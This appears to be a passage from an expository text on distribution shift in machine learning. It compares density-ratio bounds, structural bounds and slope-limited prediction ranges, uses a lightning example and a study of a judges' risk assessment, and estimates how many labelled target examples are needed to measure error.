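Suppose f* is x + x² and the training inputs cover [0, 1]. The slope there runs from 1 to 3, and f*(1) is 2. With q = 1, the value at x = 2 must be between 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 3 = 5. At x = 1.5, it must be between 2.5 and 3.5. In general, the method calculates such limits from every training input and keeps the tightest.

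Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that matches f* on the training inputs and meets the assumption lies within the range, and that the range can't be any narrower. Inside the training data, the upper and lower limits coincide, so predictions there don't change. Further from the training data, the range usually widens, which is a sign that users are extrapolating.

But the range can miss the true value if the assumption behind it is wrong. The true value at x = 2 is 6, which is outside the range because the slope keeps increasing after x = 1. With q = 2 the answer is exactly 6, since the second derivative is 2 everywhere. A developer can't use the training data to decide which order to use, because the two choices differ only in what they assume about the unseen region. Many ordinary methods implicitly make a stronger assumption. Ensembles of decision trees, for example, predict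 a constant beyond the edge of the data.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied the scoring rule for judges in Dane County, assume a limit on how fast the outcome can change with the inputs, called a Lipschitz condition. In the lightning example, suppose that changing either temperature or rain alters the chance by at most 30 percentage points. The chance on warm wet days must then be within 30 points of both 10% and 15%, which puts it between 0 and 40%. That range includes the additive prediction of 20%, but it also allows a substantial interaction.

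The limit is hard to choose. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the effect of showing judges the risk assessment at each total of risk points, then set the limit at three times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates. For people below the threshold for a warning flag, the limit was 0.047 per point, which was informative. For people above it, the limit was 1.3 per point. Effects can only lie between −1 and 1, so that limit ruled out almost nothing.

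They also describe a version for additive models, which limits the slope of each feature's function separately and adds up the ranges. A new combination of familiar values gets a single prediction if the data determine the separate functions, but a new value of one feature gets a range that depends on how far it is from the values in the data. This covers a case where τ is infinite for ordinary additive models. If no training day is above 30 °C and the chance can change by at most 2 points per degree, the prediction for a day at 33 °C is uncertain by at most 6 points in each direction.

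Allowing interactions makes the ranges much wider. With unlimited data, the additive model for the Dane County outcomes would have determined every prediction. After Ben-Michael and colleagues added interactions between pairs of risk factors, the width of the ranges was over 75% of its maximum even without sampling error. They settled on an additive model for the effect of the assessment and left the outcomes themselves unrestricted. They could make this weaker assumption because the assessment had been tested in a randomised trial.

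### Which assumptions can be checked

The ratio bound assumes a lot about the two distributions and almost nothing about the true function. A structural bound allows much larger changes in the inputs but assumes a lot about the function. Ranges are in between. All three assume that the same f* applies under both distributions.

| | Ratio bound | Structural bound | Range from a slope limit |
|---|---|---|---|
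| Assumption about the inputs | Density ratio is at most C | τ is finite | None, but distant inputs get wide ranges |
| Assumption about f* | None | Belongs to F, or nearly | Changes no faster than the limit |
| What unlabelled target inputs can show | That C is too large to use | How large τ is, for some classes | How far the inputs are from the training data |
| What requires target labels | Whether f* is the same | Whether f* is the same and fits F on new inputs | Whether f* is the same and obeys the limit on new inputs |

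With unlabelled target inputs, developers can train a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs and convert its probabilities into density ratios. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a sufficiently good classifier gives ratios that are accurate enough for importance weighting, once the largest are cut off. These estimates still can't establish an upper limit on C. Developers can also use these inputs to estimate τ for linear models, or to check, for additive models on tables, whether every feature value in the target also occurs in the source.

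None of this gives any information about ε_F, because M could be 0 or 1 in the lightning example without any change in the inputs. Without target labels, a structural assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the subject, such as a physical law which implies that two effects add. A good fit to the source data is weak evidence by comparison, especially if a more flexible model would fit equally well and predict something different.

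If C is known to be moderate, the ratio bound is the safer choice, because an unexpected interaction can't invalidate it. When the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, the bound gives no limit on the error, and developers have to rely on structure or collect some target labels.

Developers often don't need many labelled target examples. From a hundred labelled warm wet days, they could estimate the chance of lightning on such days to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 20% from 40%. With labels of 0 or 1 and predictions between them, about 740 randomly chosen target examples are enough to estimate the average squared gap between prediction and label to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. This holds for any C, any τ and any true function, provided the examples were not used in training. The gap includes label noise, so it can only overstate the target error.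 When developers compare two models on the same target distribution, the noise cancels from the expected difference.
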